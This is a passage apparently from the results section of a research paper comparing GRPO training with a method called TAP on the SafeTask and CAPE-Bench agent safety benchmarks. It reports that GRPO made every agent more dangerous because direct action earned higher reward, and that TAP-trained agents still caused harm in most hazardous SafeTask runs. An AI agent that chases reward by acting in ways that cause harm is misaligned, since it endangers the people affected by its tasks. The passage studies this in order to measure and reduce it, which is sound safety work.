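GRPO made every agent more dangerous than before training, which is expected if acting directly has the higher mean reward. TAP reversed this in every case, but by very different amounts. On SafeTask, both TAP agents still caused harm in most hazardous runs. On CAPE-Bench, the OLMo agent's completion rate was 10 points lower with TAP than with GRPO, while its harm rate was only 6.5 points below the untrained model's.
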